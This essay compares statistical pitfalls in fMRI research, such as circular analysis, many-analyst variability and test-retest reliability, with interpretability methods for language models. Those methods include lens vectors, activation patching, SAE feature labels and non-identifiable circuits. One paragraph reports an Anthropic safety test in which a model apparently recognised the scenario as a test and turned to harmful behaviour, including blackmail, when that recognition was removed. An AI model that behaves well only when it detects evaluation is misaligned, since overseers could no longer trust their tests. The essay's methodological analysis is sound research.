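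The theory also suggests that routine processing should not need the workspace. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each word, two-step reasoning collapsed under the heaviest version of the treatment, but the model still judged a text's sentiment about as well as before. These results don't depend on the theory being right about brains, and the paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic's announcement for general readers opens by discussing people's "consciously accessible" thoughts, which makes it easier for readers to conclude that the model does have experiences.

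Anthropic also published invited comments by outside researchers in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark and describe the swap as "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". They also note that the brain's workspace maintains information through loops of activity, which a language model lacks within a single pass through its layers. They add that human working memory holds perhaps three or four items, while the lens showed about 25 active words at a time, although many of these were facets of the same idea.

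Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish a privileged set of representations from a unified stream and from a full global workspace. They find strong support for a privileged set but are not convinced that its members belong to a single mechanism. One reason is that the lens selects vectors for their effect on later output, so it should find influential vectors even if each one influences the output in a different way.

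Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts the central claim that models store intermediate results in a readable form, and considers the philosophical comparison the least interesting part. His team tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Some results held up, including those on multilingual text. But for two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed.

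Nanda suspects the cause was overly easy questions, the weaker model, or a mistake by his team. He also offers a simpler explanation for some two-step answers. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction. A model could then combine "something French" with "a capital" in parallel, without first working out the country. He thinks the timing evidence rules this out for Claude, which seems right, but the spider-style result has yet to be shown convincingly on Qwen.

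### When an intervention misleads

A swap can also succeed through a mechanism that has little to do with how the network normally works. Changing activations along a chosen direction may switch on an alternative pathway, a problem that Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda described in 2023. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes this among its examples of illusions.

The arithmetic is simple. Imagine activations with just two values. The first is 1 for spiders and −1 for ants, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second controls the answer, but is always 0 in normal operation. A researcher who doesn't know this picks the diagonal direction between them:

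v = (1, 1) / √2

The spider activations are (1, 0) and the ant activations are (−1, 0). Along v, these measure 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the researcher can tell spiders from ants perfectly well. To patch in the ant, the researcher moves the spider activations along v until they measure the same as the ant's:

(1, 0) − √2 · v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The patch changes the second value, which had been dormant, from 0 to −1, and this changes the answer. The network was not using the readable value, but the result makes it look as if the network uses v to tell spiders from ants.

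Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most people would accept can also count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attributed the illusions Makelov's team found in practice to how it trained and evaluated its interventions. The example above still works, so the disagreement is mainly about how often real networks resemble it and what to call those cases.

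A lens vector could in principle have the same make-up. The France and China experiment makes this less likely, because a dormant pathway would need working connections to capitals, languages and continents, and training seems unlikely to build all of those and leave them unused.

*Steering*, in which researchers add or subtract a direction at a chosen strength, is weaker evidence than a swap. Pushing along a direction can change a network's output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction, and a strong enough push along almost any direction will disturb the network. When Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions in the latent thoughts that mattered most for arithmetic, answers changed about as often as when they amplified random directions. Only removal distinguished the two sets, since removing the important directions damaged performance and removing random ones had no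 effect.

Nanda's team got the opposite result with Qwen. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean". Qwen normally explains the joke when given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team steered against those tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Removing the tokens had little effect, however, and Nanda concedes that it is always hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model. Aswal and colleagues cite later work by the same group in which lens readouts suggested that a model was using a strategy, but interventions on the vectors did not support this.

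The stakes are higher when the behaviour is misconduct. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", as though the model had recognised the scenario as a test, and removing those vectors led to harmful behaviour that had not otherwise appeared. This could mean that the model had behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested. Nanda raises a more mundane possibility, that the intervention mainly stopped the model from writing those words, and a model that has not written "this is a test" then acts differently. He still expects some real effect, because the model did not resort to blackmail even in the original runs where it did not mention a test. Researchers could check by blocking the words only in the output, leaving the internal activations alone, and seeing whether misconduct rises by as much.

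## Circular analysis and hand-picked examples

Researchers picked the spider swap and the Dallas graph from many examples they could have shown. Brain-imaging researchers also pick which voxels to discuss, since nobody can discuss 100,000 one at a time. Picking does no harm if they then test their choice on new data. In a *circular analysis*, also known as double dipping, they choose part of the data because it shows an effect and then measure the effect in that same part. This exaggerates the effect and can show a strong one where none exists.

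### How noise turns into a strong correlation

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues illustrated circular analysis by comparing ten days of temperature readings from Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 securities in New York. They kept only the securities that correlated most strongly with the temperature, then averaged those correlations and got −0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1. The result was worthless because, with so many securities, some were bound to correlate strongly with the temperature over ten days by chance.

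They also simulated 1,000 brain-imaging studies. Each had ten imaginary people with a random score on a personality test and random signals in 10,000 voxels, so no voxel had anything to do with personality. The analysis went as follows:

1. Correlate each voxel's signal with the test scores across the ten people. Most correlations are weak, but with so few people some are very strong.
2. Keep the voxels with a positive correlation and a p-value below 0.01. With ten people, this takes a correlation of at least about 0.7, which dozens of voxels reach by luck.
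3. Average the signal over those voxels for each person, and correlate the average with the scores.

The final correlation is bound to be very high, because the second step discarded every voxel with a correlation below 0.7. Averaging the remaining voxels raises it further, since they all happen to match the scores while the rest of their noise cancels out. A scatter plot of the ten people would show a neat line, which would reassure readers that the result did not come from one or two unusual people.

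Correcting for multiple comparisons, as Bennett's team did with the salmon, would remove most of these voxels. But the correction only helps the researcher decide whether a voxel's correlation is real. The correlation reported for a voxel that passes still tends to be too high, because a voxel is more likely to pass when noise has raised its correlation.

### The dispute over "voodoo correlations"

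Vul and colleagues had become suspicious because published correlations looked too good. In a 2003 study of social rejection, for example, the distress that 13 people reported correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Errors in either measurement normally weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means how closely a repeated measurement agrees with the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. Vul and colleagues estimated that personality and emotion scales rarely exceed 0.8 and voxels rarely exceed 0.7. Even if the true correlation were perfect, researchers should then expect to observe at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. (The paper prints 0.74.)

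The team found 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and traits of this kind, many of them above the ceiling. They asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations and received replies about 53 of the articles. In 28 of those, the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with the trait, then reported the correlation from the same data.

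One of the articles appeared to show that men and women process jealousy in different parts of the brain. Activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another region showed the reverse. But the researchers had picked the insula location because its activity correlated with jealousy in men, and the other location because its activity correlated with jealousy in women. Each choice favored a high correlation in only one sex, so random data could have produced the same contrast.

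The paper circulated before publication under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that testing every voxel for a correlation is a valid way to find where one exists, and that the published number just describes what the test found. They said that noise rarely produces very large correlations in samples of typical size, and estimated that the correlations were inflated by only 0.12 on average.

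They also disputed the ceiling. Lieberman told Lehrer, in *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*, that an average grocery price of $3 doesn't mean a shop has no $12 items. He is right that a ceiling based on average reliabilities doesn't apply to every study. With reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, for example, the ceiling would be about 0.92.

Vul's team answered in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations”* (2009). The typical study had 18 participants, but the studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 and never had more than 16. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses. The team knew of only one study that researchers had reanalysed without the circularity. Its correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, which means it explained 31 per cent of the differences between people instead of 66 per cent. That drop is much bigger than 0.12, though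 one case isn't enough to establish the usual size of the problem.

Despite their tone, both sides by then accepted that the correlations were inflated, and Vul's team had no objection to using a properly corrected map to find a location. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, mostly blamed the inflation on small samples combined with strict thresholds. The weak point in Lieberman's defence is that researchers had treated the numbers as more than description. One had called his correlations "insanely strong" in a university press release. Lieberman had co-written a paper saying that brain activity explained nearly five times as much of a certain ability as a questionnaire did.

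### Circular analysis beyond correlations

The same year, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues looked for this mistake in all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers (42 per cent) and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because a claim might not depend on the circular analysis and the distortion might be small.

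Their own demonstration used scans of people who judged either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. The team used all the data to select voxels that differed between conditions, then split the data in half, training a classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The test was unfair because the test half had already been used to select the voxels. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with more than 90 per cent accuracy, and it did equally well on random numbers.

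When the team selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, 50 per cent. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75 per cent. The circular analysis had exaggerated a real finding and produced a false one, and the original results gave no way to tell them apart. Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results", and point out that this makes it attractive to authors, reviewers and editors.

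Interpretability researchers can repeat this mistake with probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 30 layers, tests them all on the same 100 sentences and reports the best one. If the probes had learned nothing and their errors were independent, the best would still typically score about 60 per cent on a yes-or-no question. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the layer with one set of sentences and measuring accuracy with another.

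### The sentences that excite a neuron most

Labelling a feature from its strongest examples involves a different kind of selection. A network computes the same activations each time it processes the same sentence, so measurement noise doesn't explain why a sentence tops a feature's list. The risk is assuming that the feature responds to the same thing in other text.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading it can be to label a neuron from its top examples in one dataset. They fed BERT about 164,000 questions from Quora and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. The examples they give all ask about the meaning of a song. When they used sentences from Wikipedia instead, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. The top examples from novels described characters taking things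 out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections could have given the neuron a plausible label that didn't fit the top examples from the other two.

The team then showed two annotators sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were a neuron's strongest examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. They also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets that the team had made by picking a random direction in the space of activations and taking the sentences furthest along it. This makes the neuron result weaker evidence that neurons have meanings. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

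Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens mainly because BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction in activation space are likely to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own part of that space, so a different group of similar sentences is furthest along the same direction in a new collection. Finding a pattern in the top ten is therefore almost as predictable as finding high correlations among voxels chosen for their high correlations.

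Within a single collection, about a quarter of the word-neuron pairs the team tested showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. Some trends carried over between collections, but fewer than a tenth of the pairs showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to SAE features, which are designed to have cleaner meanings, but they still rely heavily on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model judge whether a feature has a single clear meaning, and its instructions describe the most active words in each passage as "the primary evidence". The choice of text also still matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the procedure and notes that the text collection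 determines which features researchers can score at all.

### Testing a label on fresh text

Scoring a label on the passages used to write it is circular. A description such as "questions about songs" fits those passages because it summarises them. Recent studies avoid this in several ways. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses one set of articles to write descriptions and another to test them, with about 500,000 tokens in each. It also uses two language models, each testing the descriptions the other wrote.

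Researchers can also make an SAE look better by dropping the features that nobody can explain and averaging the scores of the rest, but that average is a poor measure of the SAE as a whole. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) therefore draws 1,000 features at random and counts all of them, including those whose descriptions match none of the passages that activate them. It finalizes each description before scoring begins. In a separate check for reusable concepts, the judge sees passages from new documents but not how strongly each one activated the feature.

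SAEs do seem to perform worse when their explanations are tested on a wider range of examples. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tested each feature's explanation on 50 passages that activated the feature, five from each of ten levels of activity, and 50 that did not. Explanations of transcoder features held up better on the weaker examples than explanations of SAE features. A test confined to the strongest examples would have hidden much of that difference. Most labels still work on fresh text, though. In the test by Tian's team, only about six per cent of well-labelled features failed.

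Interpretability researchers can also get new text much more easily than neuroscientists can get new scans. A neuroscientist with 12 volunteers loses a lot by setting half the data aside, but an interpretability researcher can run another million sentences through the model.

Testing a label on more sentences from the same source may not help, though. If Bolukbasi's team had labelled neuron 221 from half of the Quora questions and tested the label on the other half, "the meaning of songs" would probably have passed. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a more demanding test. It checks whether text that fits the description activates the feature and whether similar text just outside the description leaves it inactive. For neuron 221, questions about the meaning of poems would be a good first test.

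### Prompts where the circuit came out clean

Anthropic's circuit researchers are unusually open about how they chose their examples. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The examples in their paper are success cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample".

In one of the best-known examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet, ending the second line with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing the planned word at the line break altered the ending, while making the same change at other positions had no effect. This is good evidence that the model planned its rhyme in this poem. However, the team reports in a footnote that it found features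 for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

None of this is circular in the way the jealousy study was, because Lindsey and colleagues chose a case for its interesting graph and then intervened in the model itself, which could have proved them wrong. They describe their examples as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a particular context. One good case is enough for that, however many others they passed over. The one-quarter figure depends on which prompts the team tried and what they found satisfying, so it is not a general success rate for the method.

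The defence is weaker for claims about frequency. The paper's introduction says that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally. That may be true, but selected successes can't establish it, much as Lieberman's maps could show where a correlation was but not how strong it was. To support "routinely", researchers would need to define a set of prompts in advance, analyse all of them and report failures as well as successes.

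Outsiders can now check how often the method gives a clear answer for some models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets anyone draw attribution graphs for several popular models with public weights, on prompts they choose. The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku are not public, so only Anthropic can check how often that model plans its rhymes.

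## Same data, different answers: analytic freedom and explanations that fit equally well

Researchers who fix their prompts in advance and report every result still have to choose how to analyse the results. *Analytic flexibility* is the range of defensible choices in an analysis that can change its result. Unlike circular analysis, it doesn't involve a mistake. Two careful teams can follow accepted practice and reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) call this the "many-analysts" problem in *One data set, many analysts*. Teams could in principle avoid it by agreeing on one procedure, but with neural networks, that procedure may pick one explanation out of many that fit equally well.

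### Seventy teams, one set of scans

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams fMRI scans of the same 108 people. Each person had done one of two versions of a task that involved accepting or rejecting gambles that could win or lose them money. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes this task as a common way to study decisions under risk. The organisers had written nine yes-or-no hypotheses beforehand, each about whether the signal in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the gambles, such as the size of the possible loss. The teams were free to choose their methods, and no two chose the same workflow.

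The teams agreed well on some hypotheses and poorly on others. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary on fMRI, reports that 84 per cent of teams answered yes for one hypothesis, but as few as 6 per cent (four teams) did for others. For five of the nine hypotheses, the share was between about a fifth and just over a third. Normally only one team analyses a dataset and publishes the answer. For the hypothesis that 37 per cent of the teams confirmed, readers would have read either that the effect exists or that it doesn't, depending on which team had the scans.

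The organisers also ran prediction markets in which researchers bet on how many teams would report each effect. The bettors, even those with first-hand knowledge of the dataset, expected more positive results than the teams reported.

Before the teams applied a threshold, many of their maps were highly correlated even when their answers differed. A yes-or-no question can easily turn similar maps into different answers. For example, if two teams use a threshold of 3.1 and get t values of 3.0 and 3.2 at the same spot, they reach opposite conclusions from almost identical measurements. *The Failure of Blobology* likewise attributes part of the disagreement to the yes-or-no format. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps across teams, they found a significant consensus about which regions were active.

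*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* uses the maps from 55 of the teams to study ways to combine such results. This kind of analysis assumes that every team's method is correct, so an error that most teams share would remain after averaging.

Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, had already shown how quickly the choices multiply. He took a single experiment and identified ten steps in its analysis for which published studies used different methods, with two to four options at each step. Six steps had two options, three had three and one had four, which gives

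2⁶ × 3³ × 4 = 6,912

different pipelines. Five ways of correcting for multiple comparisons brought the total to 34,560 maps. Some results hardly depended on the pipeline, while others varied a lot. A researcher who wants a positive result therefore has plenty of chances to find one, and an honest researcher who runs only one pipeline can't tell how typical its result is.

Neuroscientists are still working out which analysis choices matter most. For *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) ran 24 typical pipelines on scans of 1,080 people and released the results for others to study. They describe the root causes of the variation in results as an open question.

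### The choices behind a circuit

Researchers looking for a circuit face similar decisions. They must choose which prompts should represent the behaviour, how to knock out a component, how to measure the effect, and how much a component must matter before they include it. Shi's team reached conflicting conclusions depending on whether they knocked out connections by replacing their values with zeros or with values from a similar sentence.

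Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied these choices systematically on models that are now small and old. They examined *activation patching*, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its network activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that no longer leads to "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but restore one component to its value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters.

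One common way to corrupt the prompt is to swap the key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum". Another is to add random noise to the numbers that represent them. Both methods seem reasonable, but they gave different results about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with an influential earlier claim. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

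Zhang and Nanda then studied the names task, in which the model has to pick "Mary" over "John". An earlier study had traced this behaviour to a set of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. When they measured the effect on the probability of the right name, noise and swapping each detected six of the 13 main heads, but the two sets differed. With noise, another head that normally helps the model appeared to harm it.

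They suspect that noise puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that some components stop working as usual. They recommend swapping words instead of adding noise, and measuring the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names, because the probability of the right name can miss components that work against that name. This advice removes some of the flexibility, but researchers who follow it still have to choose their prompts and threshold.

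### How much a circuit can change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested a wider range of choices. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama 3.2, a more recent model from Meta with a billion parameters. The three tasks were choosing the right name, completing a year with a later one, and matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. To compare two circuits, the team calculated

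overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one of them)

This number, known as the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

The variation begins before researchers identify a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the team calculated exactly how much each connection mattered on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so a connection's importance depends heavily on the prompt. Researchers normally use quicker estimates because the exact calculation takes two runs of the model for every connection on every prompt. The standard deviation of these estimates was often larger than the mean.

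The team then drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and looked for a circuit with each. The circuits overlapped by 0.56 on average, well short of the average above 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring on this test before calling a circuit stable. With newly generated or reworded prompts, the overlap was about 0.8, although these averages don't cover quite the same tasks because the team did not reword the verb prompts.

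Changing the method could alter the circuit much more. For the year task in one version of Llama, the team tried seven combinations of settings. Six of the circuits matched the model about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19 or 20 per cent of prompts. But one of the six had 28 connections and another had ten, and they shared only three. Two teams that each tried only one of these combinations would have published very different diagrams with almost the same score.

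Other comparisons in the study are less informative. For the names task in the same model, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so they were poor explanations. The overlap score also counts every connection equally, so the circuits might share a stable core of important connections while the minor ones vary, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. That would resemble the brain maps, which agreed fairly well until each team reduced its map to yes-or-no answers.

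### What a 70-team study of one network would involve

Méloux and colleagues chose all the settings themselves, so their study can't show how much independent teams would disagree. Several teams examined the same model in the exercise Amodei described, but they were looking for a planted fault. An interpretability version of the 70-team study would give every team the same open model and the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model works out an intermediate answer before the final one, or whether a particular attention head takes part. The teams would choose their own prompts, knockouts and thresholds.

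The organisers should also know some of the answers. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, many teams analysed the same recordings from another brain-imaging method, and some of the hypotheses they tested already had strong support from earlier research. Interpretability researchers could go further by including one network built to contain a known mechanism and another with random weights. This would show whether the teams were right as well as whether they agreed.

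Each team would submit its importance scores for every component along with its circuit. If the scores agreed but the circuits didn't, different thresholds would be the likely cause, and researchers could largely solve the problem by publishing the scores. If the circuits differed greatly but all passed the same tests, standardising the analysis would not be enough, because researchers could not use those tests to tell the explanations apart.

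### Two pathways to the same answer

A question is *non-identifiable* if several incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help, because all the explanations fit that too. Agreeing on a procedure doesn't help either, because everyone would then make the same arbitrary choice.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal example. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is

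Y = A or B

So Y is 1 if at least one of the components is 1. Since both copy X, Y always equals X. To test a possible circuit, a researcher sets every component outside it to 0 and compares the circuit's output with the model's.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
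| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the model perfectly on ordinary inputs (the first two columns). Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here A alone and B alone are equally small. They can't choose between the two with any other rule that treats A and B alike, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged. Preferring the smallest circuit also rules out the only complete answer, that the model has both pathways.

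The researcher can distinguish the circuits by forcing one component at a time. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both components matches the model in every column.

When pathways are redundant, the same component can still look irrelevant in one intervention and sufficient in another. If X is 1 and the researcher deletes A, B keeps the output at 1, so A appears not to matter. Deleting B instead makes B appear not to matter. But if the researcher starts from X = 0 and switches A on, A alone produces the whole answer. The same problem can arise in activation patching, where some researchers damage one component in a normal run and others repair one component in a corrupted run.

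Real networks do contain redundancy, such as the shortcut to "Austin" in the Dallas study. In other studies, researchers deleted components that seemed important, and the rest of the network compensated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a large network's redundant pathways can vary with the input. Researchers therefore don't know in advance which interventions would separate these pathways.

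### Every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that fit a trained network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Méloux and colleagues searched in both directions that interpretability researchers use.

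They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these, they then tried to assign every neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 complete interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000.

Then the team started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. There are many ways to compute exclusive or. For example, one could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check for the first without the second and for the second without the first. The team tested two algorithms with a measure called *interchange intervention accuracy*. A researcher replaces the value in the part of the network that supposedly holds an intermediate result with the value from a different input, then checks whether the output changes as the algorithm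 predicts. The spider-and-ant swap used the same idea. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and the team found 159 ways of placing them in the network.

These totals overstate the number of different explanations, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. But two different algorithms did pass a demanding causal test in one network, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in the team's experiments.

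As the networks' layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The team also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. This gives some reason for hope about language models, which learn a huge number of tasks and may have less spare capacity for each. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ from their toy models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why.

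### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Interchange interventions come from a theory set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The paper offers the theory as a foundation for interpretability, partly to prevent "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if intervening on the network has the same effect as making the matching change in the algorithm. To decide which changes match, researchers need an *alignment map*, which translates between network activations and the algorithm's variables.

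*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this translation can be as complicated as one likes, then under certain assumptions a perfect translation exists between any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that some setting of each layer can produce any given output. A complicated enough translation can then carry out the algorithm itself, much as a long enough codebook can turn any text into any message.

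The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a translation, or that it would work on new inputs. So the team trained translations on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a version of the names task. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible translation, the results of interchange interventions on randomly initialised models matched the algorithm's predictions 100 per cent of the time. The team also aligned the algorithm, though less perfectly, with two trained models that had never learned the task.

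This false positive is more worrying than a probe that succeeds on a random network, because here the interventions supported an algorithm that the network could not have learned.

The flexible translations did not always succeed. In a separate experiment on a much smaller network, one of three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of translation the team used, probably because even the most flexible translation was too small.

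As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler translations became good enough, but a linear one came close to a perfect score only once training was complete. Linear translations are roughly those that treat each variable as a set of directions in the network's activations, as most interpretability research already does. Allowing only these would have distinguished the random models from the trained one. But that restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't, so researchers who adopt it may miss real mechanisms. Researchers who allow any translation, however, can find mechanisms that aren't there, and the team knows of no principled way to choose a point in between.

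One reason to be cautious about this criticism is that much of it comes from one laboratory in Grenoble, which produced both studies by Méloux and contributed to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. But Sutter's team, in Switzerland, reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and that researchers should try to find it. They can reasonably say that these results show only that the tests are too weak. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests ways to strengthen them, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, without rejecting realism, that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. Non-identifiability is therefore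 a bigger problem for realists than for anyone else.

Pragmatists only want an explanation that lets them predict what a model will do and change it when necessary. On this view, several explanations can be equally good. Classical mechanics provides a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

That answer works when the rival explanations have the same implications for everything their users want to do. The circuit containing only A fails this test. It predicts the output correctly on every ordinary input, but a developer who deleted A to stop the model from ever outputting 1 would find that B still produced it. If the output were instructions for making a weapon, the model would be just as dangerous as before, even though the developer had an accurate explanation of its behaviour. Pragmatists therefore have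 to say what an explanation is for and test it on the interventions that this use requires.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself takes a pragmatic view, and recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit. In the example, before anyone has forced A or B, they would report that either pathway is enough to explain the output. Such reports would produce less striking diagrams, but many useful findings would survive. For example, the swap that produced "Sacramento" still shows that an internal representation of the state can determine the answer, even if the model has other routes to "Austin".

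## Test-retest reliability: does the finding come back?

The 70 teams disagreed about a single set of scans. If the same 108 people had been scanned again a few months later, the data would have changed too. *Test-retest reliability*, the agreement between repeated measurements of the same people, matters most for diagnosis. A doctor can't rely on a test that puts a patient in the high-risk group in March and the low-risk group in June when the patient hasn't changed.

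### A strong group result can rank people badly

fMRI researchers usually measure reliability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from measurement error)

An ICC near 1 means people's scores differ mainly because the people differ, and an ICC near 0 means the differences are mostly error. By a common convention, values below 0.4 are poor, 0.4 to 0.6 fair, 0.6 to 0.75 good, and above 0.75 excellent.

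In this invented example, four people do two tasks on two days. Each number is the percentage rise in one brain region's signal during a task.

| Person | Task A, first scan | Task A, second scan | Task B, first scan | Task B, second scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Every column averages 0.5, and everyone's score moves by 0.1 between scans, so both tasks have the same measurement error (a variance of about 0.0067). In task A, people differ a lot (a between-person variance of about 0.0533), so the ICC is 0.0533 / (0.0533 + 0.0067), or 0.89. In task B, scores on the first scan don't predict who will score high on the second, and the ICC is 0.

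Yet task B gives the stronger group result, because people respond to it similarly, which makes the standard error small and the t value large. For the first scan, t is about 12 in task B and about 4 in task A. A researcher who wants to show that the region responds to a task would therefore choose task B, even though it does not show which people respond most.

Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, argue that researchers designed fMRI tasks to show how the average brain responds, which meant keeping differences between people small. Researchers later used the same tasks to look for signs of who is at risk of anxiety or depression.

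The team collected 56 articles covering 90 experiments and about 1,000 people. Researchers had reported every ICC they calculated for 77 of the experiments, and the average was 0.397, just inside the poor range. For the other 13, they had reported only the values that passed some cutoff, which was enough to raise the average to 0.705, in the good range.

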